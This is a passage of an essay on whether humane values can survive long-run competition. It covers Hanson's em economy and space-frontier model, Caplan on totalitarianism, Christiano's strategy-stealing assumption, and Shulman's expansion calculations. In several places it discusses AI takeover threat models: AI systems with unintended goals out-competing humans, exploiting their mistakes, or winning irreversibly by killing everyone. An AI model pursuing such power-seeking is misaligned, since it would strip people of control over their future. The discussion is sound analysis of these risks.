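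Hanson calls all of this delusion, which conflates mistakes with preferences that selection doesn't reward. Someone who pays for useless medicine has made a mistake, but a couple who want two children and free weekends may not be mistaken about anything. Hanson and his critics disagree about whether a preference is worse because selection doesn't reward it.

He also allows that a few present decisions about nuclear weapons or "rampaging robots" might permanently change the options open to every later generation, and he expects worldwide coordination to be far harder in the distant future than it is today. So he agrees with Bostrom that escaping competition may be possible now and may become impossible later, but he doesn't think it is worth doing.

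### Life in the age of em

Hanson describes one competitive future in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposes that brain emulations, which he calls "ems", become cheap within perhaps a century.

In *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), Alexander explains that a company with a thousand openings for programmers needs to find only one brilliant and hard-working programmer, and can then copy her. Because anyone can make more workers, wages fall until they barely cover hardware rent. Trillions of ems might exist, most of them copies of a few exceptional people.

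Copying also allows very long hours. An employer can save a copy of an em that has just had a good night's sleep. Whenever the working version gets tired, the employer can delete it and start again from the saved one, without paying for another night's sleep. An employer can also give one em every day off and make a thousand copies of it each morning, which work for 24 hours before being deleted. Every copy remembers a life of constant holiday, yet 99.9% of the ems are at work at any moment. Hanson expects many ems to be calm about deletion, since others with nearly the same memories carry on. Those who objected would get less work.

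Ordinary humans would be too slow to do anything useful, but they would start out owning everything. Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, so savings that kept pace would grow 4,096-fold in a year. He hopes that ems would respect human property because their own retirees would depend on the same laws. The era might last only a year or two, though fast-running ems would experience it as millennia.

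In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson expects his analysis to give useful insight into at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without taking them for granted. One of those assumptions, that emulations arrive before AI can do most human work, looks much weaker than it did in 2016, because AI has advanced far faster than brain emulation. That weakens his case that life under competition would be tolerable, which relies heavily on the workers starting out as people.

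### Would those lives be worth living?

Hanson argues that poor ems would escape most of what makes poverty miserable. They would never have to be hungry, ill or dirty, and virtual luxuries would cost very little. Automation would make most jobs at least modestly challenging. Since most ems would be poor, poverty would carry less shame than it does in a rich society. Most workers would also be copies of people who liked hard work. He points out that almost all humans lived on subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do.

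Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that no middle-class parent would be glad to hear this about their own child. Hanson answered, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, that he had only wanted readers to keep the fact in mind and that it wasn't his job to make them like the future.

Alexander grants that a utilitarian would struggle to fault a world whose inhabitants are happy to work eighteen hours a day. But the society in *Brave New World* also has plenty of food and full employment, and readers recoil from it because they value more than material security. He also doubts that the em world would stay as Hanson describes it. Employers could adjust their workers' minds, as Bostrom had pointed out, until the ems never got distracted and wanted only to work. He sees ems as a stage on the way to an economy that keeps growing with nobody left to benefit, in which banks run by algorithms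 lend to companies run by algorithms that sell only to one another.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that human traits spread because they were useful, and that many would still be useful to an em. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People whose minds wander notice problems they would miss if they stayed focused. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships, which matter at work. He adds that the people we most admire tend to be workaholics, and counts Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, as one of them. If Alexander's working hours have value, an em's could too.

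This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a life centred on work is worthless, but it is less convincing as a forecast. One reader pointed out under the post that someone would only need to improve one em slightly for its copies to take over a whole industry. If that happened often enough, little of the original person might remain. Hanson limits his claim to the early em era and says he isn't offering any long-term assurances.

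Caplan's main objection is that humans would control the ems. In a July 2016 post, he argues that most people wouldn't regard ems as human, so the law wouldn't either, and that the humans who made the first ems would choose whom to copy and how to treat the copies. They could pick docile people, threaten a few dozen copies to find out how much each could do, and then demand as much from all the others. He concludes that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. This doesn't trouble him because he doubts that they would be conscious, but anyone who thinks they would be should find the prediction horrifying.

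Hanson replies that most people in history weren't slaves, even where competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work. He expects ems to resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, and doubts that torture would improve their work. Caplan counters that Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed, and they built the bomb. Hanson then posted a quick review of research on slavery. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Bradley Hansen (2016) objected that some of the review's statements were wrong and others open to challenge.

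The two economists never settled the matter. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson recounts that he challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan judged them 80% wrong, while Hanson counted 63% from the same details and attributed half of that to Caplan picturing ems as literally robot-like. They disagree largely about which treatment would get the best work out of ems, which nobody has yet built. Neither claims that competition would favour happy workers for the sake of their happiness.

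### Selected values and good values

Hanson makes a more general argument in *On Evolved Values* (2021). Evolution has given people a muddle of habits and desires that tended to produce many descendants in the conditions their ancestors faced. He predicts that, with enough further selection, our descendants will know plainly that they value having more descendants, because a simple, explicit goal is easier to pursue in unfamiliar surroundings. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

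He has nonetheless got used to it. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Alexander quotes, he suggests that em lives may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers' lives, or farmers' from foragers', and he asks readers to see the era from its residents' point of view before fighting to prevent it. Our ancestors would have been appalled by us, but few people today take that as evidence that modern values are worse. If selection shaped both our values and our descendants', the origin of our values gives us no reason to think they are better.

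That is a fair point against anyone who treats present values as a neutral standard, but it doesn't show that later values will be good. Bostrom's dystopias depend on the difference between being fit, meaning good at multiplying, and being worth having. Critics of evolutionary ethics have long drawn the same distinction. Fieser (2001), in *Evolution and Ethics*, lists the philosopher G. E. Moore's objection that being good isn't the same as being more evolved. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, observes that even "success" is a value term, so anyone who uses it has to pick a standard. Leaving many descendants is one possible standard, but biology doesn't require anyone to adopt it.

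The spread of farming shows that a way of life can outcompete others while leaving people worse off. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so their numbers grew and they won most of the fights over territory. Yet Assadi notes that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Someone judging the outcome after a thousand years would have had good reason to call it a disaster. But industrial wealth grew out of farming societies many centuries later, and few people would now undo the change.

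Alexander is impatient with people who approve of all future values in advance. He thinks they can do so only because they imagine those values as slightly more progressive versions of their own. He says they get angry when anyone describes a future with bad values. He concedes that his own values may be provincial and arbitrary, but sees no reason to stop defending them.

Hanson's practical reply in *On Evolved Values* is that people are free to put other things before reproduction, but their way of acting will then make up a shrinking share of the future. Suppose someone builds a bridge for the public good at the expense of whatever made them inclined to build it, such as their family or the culture that taught them generosity. The public gains a bridge, but fewer people will want to build bridges later.

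Hanson makes a similar point about governments, which bears on Bostrom's idea of taxing the most competitive agents and subsidising humane ones. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour whoever was best at influencing it. By this reasoning, a subsidy for friendship and music would gradually fill the world with people who were good at qualifying for the subsidy. Hanson later added that some stable arrangement might exist in which pursuing reproduction also served other values, though he thinks it would be hard to maintain for long.

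The only sure way out he sees is for a strong government over the whole civilisation to stop evolution almost entirely. He rejects this because it would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. He also believes that large institutions decay as they age, so he would expect the civilisation to cling to its old values while it declined.

### A government with no rivals

In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, Hanson argues that a world government strong enough to manage competition would probably also prevent interstellar settlement, since distant colonies would threaten its control. Even the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a reply to an order sent there would take over eight years to arrive. Keeping humanity at home could forfeit most of the potential the policy was meant to protect. The argument is weaker against some of Bostrom's other singletons,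 such as a self-enforcing moral code, because colonies where everyone already held the code would need no orders from Earth.

Caplan fears tyranny. His chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, opens with the twentieth century, when totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

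In his Econlib excerpts (2005), Caplan writes that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones didn't last. Hitler's ended in military defeat within thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was luck. He thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because it needs new leaders who still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what they learn tends to undermine their faith in it.

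A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma. It could cut its future leaders off from every outside influence and let technology stagnate, because no rival could take advantage. Its subjects would have no better-run country to compare it with. George Orwell writes, in a passage reproduced in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, that once war stops being dangerous to rulers, "technical progress can cease".

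Orwell was describing three superpowers, none of which could conquer another. So having several states keeps rulers in check only if those states can lose. This is a problem for people who hope that a strong defensive advantage will let each community live as it likes. A tyrant behind impregnable borders would be nearly as safe as one who ruled the world, although his subjects might still hear about life elsewhere.

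On Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years *and* last for a thousand years or more, and admits that this involves a good deal of guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower, but it treats Caplan's figure as the chance of perpetual totalitarianism, which is far more demanding than a thousand years. In both accounts, better surveillance, lie detection and longer lives for leaders could help such a regime survive. A later version of the profile stresses the obstacles, since a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

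Caplan concludes that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should ask whether unification is the greater threat. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that doing nothing is underrated. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) offers some support for patience. Marx looked at early industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis, but wages rose, inequality fell, and liberal societies adapted in ways nobody could have foreseen in detail. Those adaptations included the welfare state, though, so the example supports competition restrained by governments more than it supports competition left alone.

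The argument against letting competition continue is that doing nothing could be fatal. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers a world in which some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation by default. He argues that making such a world safe would require much stronger policing and global governance. Caplan takes nuclear war seriously but regards nearly all the other dangers in the 2008 collection as remote. Someone who thinks those dangers are more likely could accept his 5% estimate and still prefer a world government.

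### Hanson's present view

In recent posts Hanson has become more worried about the present. He argues that harsh competition, first through war and later through capitalism, used to weed out customs that harmed the people who followed them. In his account, nations began to restrain capitalism around 1900, and fast-changing culture has restrained both nations and capitalism since the Second World War. Rich and peaceful societies can now adopt almost any norm without soon suffering for it, so their norms drift. He thinks modern civilisation could eventually decline and be replaced by insular groups with large families, such as the Amish.

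This gives him another reason to oppose a world government that would protect shared human values. He says those values are changing so quickly that little about them is stable enough to protect. If people want to keep something unusual about their civilisation, such as open inquiry, they have to make it part of a way of life that can outcompete others. He regards capitalism as the strongest selective force available and would let it run most things. He suggests, for example, running governments for profit and having investors pay parents to raise profitable children.

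It isn't clear why competition would favor the things people most want to keep. It might favor open inquiry, because that leads to inventions, but it probably wouldn't favor care for the very old or for wild places that produce nothing to sell. In 2009 Hanson already expected wild nature to be mostly gone in the distant future, and our descendants to look back on democracy and small families as follies. He told Alexander that it was quite reasonable to worry about what we will lose. Even if capitalism wins as he hopes, he expects it to preserve only some of what people now find precious, and only with luck.

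## The case that humane values can survive competition

Hanson wants people who love open inquiry to build it into a way of life that outcompetes others. On a more hopeful view, humane values can survive without giving their holders a competitive advantage. People who hold them can compete as hard as everyone else while the contest lasts, then use the resources they gain for what they care about. If that works, humane agents grow as fast as their rivals and avoid the gap in growth rates that would shrink them from 99% of a population to 1% in nine centuries.

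### Competing first and spending later

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that selection for agents who acquire wealth and security needn't be selection against kindness, because wealth and security are useful for nearly any long-term goal. Suppose a woman wants to fill the universe with happy people and a man wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she started by making people happy, he and his descendants would take everything else. She does better to gather resources as quickly as he does, or to join with others to stop him, and make people happy later.

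History seems to be evidence against this, since the winners so far have mostly looked after themselves. Christiano offers two explanations. The first is that animals, including people, seldom plan backwards from a distant goal, so evolution gave them direct appetites for food and mates rather than relying on them to pursue these as a means to something centuries away. The second is that organisations have a similar difficulty. A firm that pursues growth for its own sake expands easily, whereas one that pursues growth as a means to another goal struggles to expand without compromising that goal.

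The other explanation is that people can't copy their values accurately. Children form their own values as they grow up. A foundation that outlives its founder has to hire staff, and their opinions slowly pull it back towards the views common among the people it recruits from. So even a very patient planner has had no reliable way to pass on the plan.

Machines that could plan over centuries and keep their goals would remove both obstacles. Selection could then act on goals directly, and Christiano argues that it would favour patience. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and earn 5% a year, compounded continuously. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 2% of her fortune each year. After three centuries the first fortune is about 400 times as large as the second. Similarly, parents who have more children to shape the future will be better represented in it, and politicians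 who care about the next century's government will use their influence to shape it instead of to win this year's victories. Preferences about one's own near-term future gradually become less influential. Christiano calls this one of the most solid features of an uncertain future, and his median expectation is that the future will be much more altruistic than the present.

But selection for patience favours all patient people equally, whatever their goals, including someone who is saving up to convert every planet to one religion. Christiano therefore also needs a claim about what people want for the very long run. He observes that people reason in a more public-spirited way about distant times than about their own near future, that most want their considered values to prevail over their hasty ones, and that even those who favour their own nation or family rarely want it to take a large part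 of civilisation's resources. He admits that his sample consists mostly of academics and intellectuals. He guesses that a successful bargain among everyone's long-term preferences would produce a future worse than his own ideal by a factor of perhaps 10, though probably not 1,000. Even a factor of 10 would mean losing nine-tenths of the value he hopes for.

He adds that committed altruists might account for most of the value in the world even with only 1% of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large, happy populations. If so, it matters a great deal whether humane agents survive as a small minority or disappear.

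However, some humane values can't wait. Investing for a thousand years doesn't feed people who are hungry today, and someone else's leisure later doesn't make up for a life without rest or friendship. Deferral protects what a civilisation eventually builds, but it doesn't help people who live and die while the competition lasts.

### Can good agents copy a winning strategy?

Christiano later named a version of the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with unintended goals might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning power they can later use for any purpose. He offered it as a premise for other arguments and did not claim that it always holds.

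Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, raised several doubts in the comments on the post. Dai argued that people make mistakes about how to get what they want. An AI system that defers to its user will go along with those mistakes, while a rival system pursuing its own goals will make fewer and can exploit the user's. People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. And if, on reflection, people would care far more about the long term than they do now, a rival that already does could gain such a large early lead that humanity would lose much of the universe's potential. Christiano agreed that such errors worried him, particularly the possibility that people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

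A reader of the 2013 essay had raised the related problem that the first machines able to keep their values for centuries may be clumsy and expensive compared with rivals built without concern for stability, and so may not survive long enough to benefit from their patience. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future looks weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. He thought it more likely than not that people would manage the transition, but would not have put the chance as high as 90%. An early, irreversible victory is a serious exception, because patience doesn't help those who have already lost everything.

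### Slack and a little altruism

Deferral requires humane people to match their rivals' efforts exactly, but in most real contests they don't need to, because a competitor can waste a fair amount and still survive.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the essayist Zvi Mowshowitz reviews Alexander's fourteen traps and finds that few have led to the outcomes Alexander feared. Coffee growers don't routinely poison their customers, most cells never turn cancerous, and most employers pay more than the minimum wage. Most countries spend a modest share of their economy on the military, even though arms races are supposed to consume national budgets, and the United States has complained for years that its allies spend too little. Mowshowitz thinks people despair because they assume that anyone who won't make sacrifices for power will lose to someone who will.

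In the next essay in the series, *Perfect Competition*, he explains what that assumption would require. Economists call a market perfectly competitive if it has many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information, free entry and exit, and no transport costs or restrictions on trade. Price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit, so sellers keep no surplus and can do only what is most efficient. If a single condition fails, some surplus may remain, and people can spend it on things that don't help them compete. Even a farmers' market, a standard textbook example of perfect competition, falls well short of these conditions.

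Some markets are worse than perfectly competitive. Mowshowitz's examples are ride-hailing and, at times, airlines. Firms invested heavily in hopes of dominating later, found that too many others had done the same, and couldn't afford to leave. But he doubts that a whole society could stay in that condition. People with no surplus stop raising children and maintaining bridges, and when the next drought or invasion comes, the order collapses and a less competitive one replaces it.

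This argument is good for the present but weak for the far future, as Mowshowitz recognises. He says that shocks might stop in a static, technologically advanced world, which would make the danger much greater. He also concedes that the resilience he describes would not hold against a very powerful AI. Imperfect competition gives humane values time, but it can't by itself protect them once technology has matured, which is when a trap could become permanent.

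Even a little altruism may help people escape a system they all hate. Alexander imagines a society in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Everyone hates the system, but nobody can safely leave it if the inhabitants are selfish strangers. If they have families, someone will eventually complain over dinner, her relatives will refuse to kill her, and the conversation can spread from one circle of friends to another. But real tyrannies have lasted for decades among people with loving families, so this process is slow at best.

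How much altruism is needed depends on how large the sacrifice is compared with the total harm it prevents. In another of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. An owner who switches hers off earns $999 and leaves the others with $699 each. She gains $299 and the others lose $999 in total, so she will keep the filter running if she values a neighbour's dollar at more than about 30 cents. An owner who values it at 5 cents will switch hers off, but she would keep it running if the same waste did the same harm to each of 10,000 farms, because the threshold would then be about 3 cents. Slight altruism therefore changes the outcome mainly where a small sacrifice spares a great many people,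 provided that the person deciding takes their losses seriously. It can also make people more willing to sign an agreement and to punish those who break it.

None of this shows that altruism would last. If profits pay for new farms, the owner with $999 can open them faster than her neighbours. The same problem arises wherever growth depends on thrift, and it would have the most time to operate in space.

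### Hanson's race for the frontier

Hanson offers the hardest test of these hopes. He set out the idea in a 1998 working paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, and described its results for general readers ten years later in a book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. The chapter asks how our descendants might live a million years from now at the edge of a spreading wave of settlement.

He assumes that technology has stopped improving, that everyone has much the same tools, that nothing travels faster than light, and that no aliens are in the way. Useful resources are concentrated in what he calls oases, such as stars, with near-empty space between them. Settlers reach an oasis by sending a seed, which might be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. The seed uses local materials to build mines, factories and power stations, and eventually launches seeds of its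 own. This consumes resources that nobody can quickly reuse.

The outcome also depends on several other assumptions. Travel between neighbouring oases is possible but risky, and no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage, so settlers have to stop often and rebuild. Neighbouring oases gain little from pooling their efforts, and an attacker loses more than it gains by capturing an occupied oasis. Settlers differ in what they want, and their descendants tend to resemble them.

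Under these conditions, the first settlers to reach a fresh oasis take the best of it, and later arrivals find it occupied or depleted. Others will overtake a colony that spends a few centuries on music before launching its seeds. After many generations, almost everyone near the frontier descends from settlers who used nearly the fastest possible strategy. This can happen without anyone being greedy, and slower settlers may be content behind the frontier.

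Hanson derives the winning strategy from a condition on how much a new colony is worth:

value of a new colony = the largest achievable total, over all the seeds it launches, of (chance that the seed founds a colony) × (value of that colony)

In the equation, a colony's only value is the later colonies it produces, and art, rest and happiness count only as a drain on resources. A colony grows as fast as it can and launches when its growth begins to slow, whatever that does to the oasis it leaves behind. Its seeds travel so fast that most are lost, and on average just one survives to start again, as with wild plants. Hanson says such settlers could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in their lives, much as subsistence farmers have.

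Settlers who fall behind through bad luck would be willing to gamble on any long shot that might get them back to the front. If every colony devoted everything to the race, the region behind the edge would be left with abandoned workings and without its best resources.

### When control becomes impossible

In Hanson's account, a strong government could prevent this, but only if it acted in time. To control the pace of settlement, it would have to ensure for a million years that nearly every settler had the same approved temperament and worked to preserve it in their neighbours and descendants.

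The critical period begins when competitive settlement first becomes possible. While the economy around Earth is still growing and inventing quickly, it can deal with runaway expeditions, because the ones it sends after them will be richer and better equipped. Once growth and invention slow down, the pursuers lose that advantage. They have the same engines as the runaways, who already have a head start.

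Distance also weakens threats and promises. Suppose the frontier is 1,000 light-years away and receding at 90% of the speed of light. A radio message gains on it by only a tenth of a light-year each year, so it takes 10,000 years to arrive. A distant target also has time to move before a weapon reaches it. When enough settlers with sufficiently varied aims are far enough away, nobody at the centre can reward or punish them, and nobody can stop the competition.

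Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his model's package of assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He says he is neither recommending the future it describes nor warning against it, and that the model can serve as a baseline for thinking about other futures even if its assumptions fail badly.

Hanson's model also leaves room for humane values. A lineage can stay competitive at the front for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of resources, at oases far behind it, to settlers who stay put, because selection works only weakly against this. A few remaining settlers can develop an oasis and repopulate its neighbours, and the first to do so can hold off invaders. The character of a whole region, long after the wave has passed, therefore depends on what the leading settlers happened to leave behind. Hanson calls those choices "somewhat arbitrary".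 Competition doesn't prevent them from being humane, though they could also be dreary or cruel.

### What a humane payload would cost

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, tried in 2012 to work out how much a humane civilisation's values would slow its expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. One wants to turn star systems into homes for people with rich and happy lives. The other, the Locusts, wants only to spread as fast as possible. Carlsmith later used the same name for agents with this goal.

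Shulman argued that the humane civilisation should at first behave almost exactly like the Locusts, sending out self-copying probes at near-maximum speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can. Unlike the Locusts' probes, these would carry instructions to put the resources to better use once that expansion is finished.

Those instructions would be a very small burden. Any probe that can cross space and rebuild an industry at its destination needs an AI system, star charts and a vast technical library, which might take up exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Shulman suggested that directives about what to do after settlement might add about one part in a billion to this. They could spell out the goal in full, or just instruct the probe to obey later messages from home. Data storage would be a small part of a probe that also carries engines, fuel, shielding and manufacturing equipment,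 so he guessed that the directives might slow the probe by around one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the humane probes would fall behind by 0.01 light-years, or less than four light-days. Chance variations in the spacing of stars, or collisions with dust, would matter far more.

The trillionth is a guess, so it is worth seeing what happens if it is wrong:

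| Speed penalty | Distance lost over 10 billion light-years |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 0.01 light-years |
| One part in a billion | 10 light-years |
| One part in a million | 10,000 light-years |
| One part in a thousand | 10 million light-years |

Even if Shulman were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the humane probes would finish only 10 light-years behind their rivals, a little over twice the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. If he were wrong by a factor of a billion, they would lose whole galaxies. The argument works because the humane probes' cargo is information, and it would fail for a civilisation that insisted on sending living passengers or letting its settlers rest between voyages.

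The expansion of the universe limits how much territory a small advantage in speed can win. The farther away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes, and beyond some billions of light-years no probe launched from here can ever reach it. Without that limit, even the smallest speed penalty would eventually be decisive. Over a trillion trillion light-years, a civilisation slower by one part in a trillion would fall a trillion light-years behind. The Locusts would surround it and take virtually everything beyond, although it might keep a region billions of light-years across.

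The finishing line also limits waste. Early on, burning a star system to speed up the next launch may win several more, so the humane civilisation would do it too. As unclaimed territory runs out, the same sacrifice gains less. The Locusts would carry on regardless, for example by dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that might help those at the front go very slightly faster. The humane civilisation could stop well before that, and it would have no reason to burn the last systems it reached. Shulman noted that an even division of the universe without such waste could be half as good as a humane monopoly, which would be a very mild loss on Bostrom's scale.

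### Patience, mutation and delay

Hanson accepted the logic, but replied that people who control a large fraction of the initial frontier can control a large fraction of the resources left at the end only if they are patient enough. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use an oasis only after it has fallen too far behind to affect the race. He thought this would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that building self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. That is fair, but somebody still has to build the probe that way, and people with humane values still need a large share of the initial frontier. If nine in ten of the first probes belong to Locusts, humane values will get about a tenth of the territory at best.

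Other readers asked who would bother to send probes that build happy civilisations, since a probe that only reproduces is simpler to make and a happy civilisation billions of light-years away does nothing for the person who pays for it. Shulman pointed out that the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and that few people would support a project to create Locusts. People launching probes with a further purpose could promise their backers defence, scientific information or even shipments of material from within the galaxy. This is plausible for the first launches, though a single rich enthusiast could still send something else.

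A more familiar worry is that copying errors could change some probes' goals, and any mutant that dropped its humane instructions and flew faster would gain ground. Like Bostrom, Shulman expected error-checking to make such mutations very rare. But error-checking protects a goal only if it was written down correctly, and it doesn't stop a probe from reasoning its way to a new interpretation of that goal.

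Some readers feared that misery during the race might outweigh the happiness it led to. A probe clever enough to plan its route might be conscious, and if every probe that ran out of fuel felt something like starvation, the total suffering could be terrible. Shulman replied that probes would consist mostly of propulsion, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, whereas the civilisations they founded could devote enormous resources to happy minds. The reader who had argued this point most strongly conceded that he had probably been somewhat too pessimistic.

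Delay is a larger problem than payload. A humane civilisation might want to think for a thousand years about what a good future is before settling the universe. A rival that left at once, at close to the speed of light, would by then be about 1,000 light-years ahead, which is 100,000 times the lead Shulman calculated. Launching first and sending instructions later would avoid most of the delay, but only if people agree beforehand on who may send them. Scruples could also be a disadvantage, because settlers who refuse to dismantle a planet with life on it, or to lie to a competitor, can't copy every strategy that a less scrupulous rival uses.

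### Defensive advantage

Deferral works only if it eventually becomes safe to stop competing. If a neighbour can seize a star system as soon as its owners switch from making weapons to making music, the owners can never switch, and their humane instructions would stay intact in storage but never be carried out.

The argument therefore depends on defenders having the advantage, which Hanson assumes they do in space. In his account, sending an invading force between stars takes so many resources that even a moderately developed colony can stay secure with far fewer. He is less sure about weapons that act from a distance. Attackers might have enough resources to use these, but the weapons would probably destroy an oasis without capturing its resources, so a conqueror would gain nothing. A power that wanted to extort tribute, or disliked its neighbours, might use them anyway.

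Shulman also thought that interstellar distances favoured the defender, and that the need for defence would interfere mainly with plans that involved the longest waits. A civilisation might want to save its fuel for trillions of years, because computers can do more with the same energy once their surroundings are colder, but it would have to guard the fuel all that time. If that proved too dangerous, it could use the fuel quickly and still support a great many good lives.

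Defensive advantages on Earth, such as the Andaman Islanders', have been temporary. MacAskill's Forethought essay adds the examples of castles and trench warfare, which favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks space might be different because defenders could still have the advantage at technological maturity, when there are no new methods of attack left to invent. Mowshowitz worries that a static world would lack the shocks that break up bad systems, but an end to invention would also stop attackers from finding new ways past good defences. Nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in a war between star systems, since that depends on weapons and engines that don't exist.

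### The first allocation

If star systems are easy to defend, whoever holds them first may keep them permanently. Owners might trade some or give them away, but Forethought argues that the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on the original one. Settling space could therefore cause lock-in even without a world government or any deliberate attempt to bring it about.

MacAskill considers several ways the first allocation might happen. Under finders keepers, the groups strongest when settlement begins would control nearly everything indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. An international body could design a fairer procedure, but if its principles were mistaken, the mistake would last just as long.

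He also thinks the moment could arrive surprisingly soon. If AI systems greatly speed up research, the necessary technology might follow within years or decades. The energy needed is small for a civilisation that can capture sunlight on a large scale. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy they could reach. Each could carry an AI system and tiny robots to build industry on arrival and set up radio telescopes for receiving further instructions.

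This picture conflicts with Hanson's, which assumes that seeds can't reliably make very long voyages. Settlers must therefore stop, rebuild and launch again, and each generation gives selection another chance to favor speed. If spacecraft can fly directly to distant galaxies, there may be only a handful of generations, or one, and selection at the frontier would have few chances to change settlers' values. The values that filled the universe would be those of the people who launched first, so the contest that mattered would take place on and around Earth before they left.

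Direct flight removes the danger that humane values will slowly erode over a million years, but it makes their survival depend far more on a short period before departure. A group with a small lead could secure a vast territory for its values, whether they were good or terrible. Rivals who feared being shut out would have strong reason to launch before they had settled what their probes should do, and each would then need to be sure that it controlled the messages sent after them.

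## The case for binding agreements among rivals

Rivals preparing to settle space would all gain by agreeing to wait until each had decided what its probes should do. Bostrom and Alexander doubt that such an agreement could hold without a supreme power to enforce it. The rivals might instead enforce it on one another, as people and states sometimes do. Whether they could depends on how soon they would notice cheating and what they could still do about it.

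### What repetition changes

In a single prisoner's dilemma, nobody can punish a defector afterwards. Suppose the same two players meet round after round, with the payoffs used earlier. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who defects in the first round gains 2 points in that round, by earning 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, by earning 1 instead of 3.

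Whether a player gains by cheating depends on how much the player cares about later rounds. Let *w* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. A weight of 0.9 means that a point next round is worth nine-tenths of a point now, perhaps because the player is impatient or because there is a 10% chance the game will end first. In today's terms, the later losses add up to 2*w* ÷ (1 − *w*), which is at least as much as the gain of 2 whenever *w* is at least one half. Players who care that much about the future can keep cooperating without an authority to enforce cooperation.

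This assumes that each player sees a defection at once. If cheating goes unseen for *k* rounds, the cheat gains 2 points in each of those rounds and loses 2 in each round after them. The first *k* rounds carry a share of 1 − *w*<sup>*k*</sup> of the total weight, and all the later rounds together carry *w*<sup>*k*</sup>. Cooperation therefore holds only if

*w*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ ½

| Weight on the next round | Latest round by which cheating must come to light |
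|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 68 |

Patience can make up for slow detection, but interstellar distances would require a great deal of it. If two civilisations are 1,000 light-years apart, news of cheating takes 1,000 years to arrive and retaliation takes at least another 1,000. With one round a year, the weight each civilisation gives the next round relative to the current one would have to be at least 0.99965. Even if both were perfectly patient, the yearly chance of something else ending their relationship would have to be below about 1 in 2,900.

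Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by cooperating alone. If players retaliate permanently, mistaking a single cooperative move for a defection ends cooperation for good. The threat of retaliation also fails if both players know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

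### A prize that ends the game

The threat of retaliation is weaker if cheating can leave the victim unable to retaliate. Suppose that a defection has a chance *p* of winning a decisive advantage, after which the winner earns 5 points in every later round. If the attempt fails, the victim retaliates as before. Cooperation now requires *w* × (1 − *p*) to be at least one half. With a weight of 0.9, cooperation breaks down once the chance of a decisive win exceeds about 44%, and above 50% it breaks down however patient the players are.

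A larger prize makes matters much worse. If the winner then earned 50 points a round instead of 5, a 4% chance of winning would be enough to make cheating worthwhile at the same weight. The other player can do the same calculation, and so has a reason to strike first.

A fisherman who cheats can't permanently drive everyone else from the sea, but a great power might hope to shut out its rivals for good with a new weapon, or by claiming galaxies that it could then defend easily. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the approach of superintelligence in one country would create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Rivals facing such a prize have to make a binding agreement before any of them can seize it, or find an arrangement that doesn't rely on punishing cheaters afterwards.

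### Ostrom's answer to Hardin

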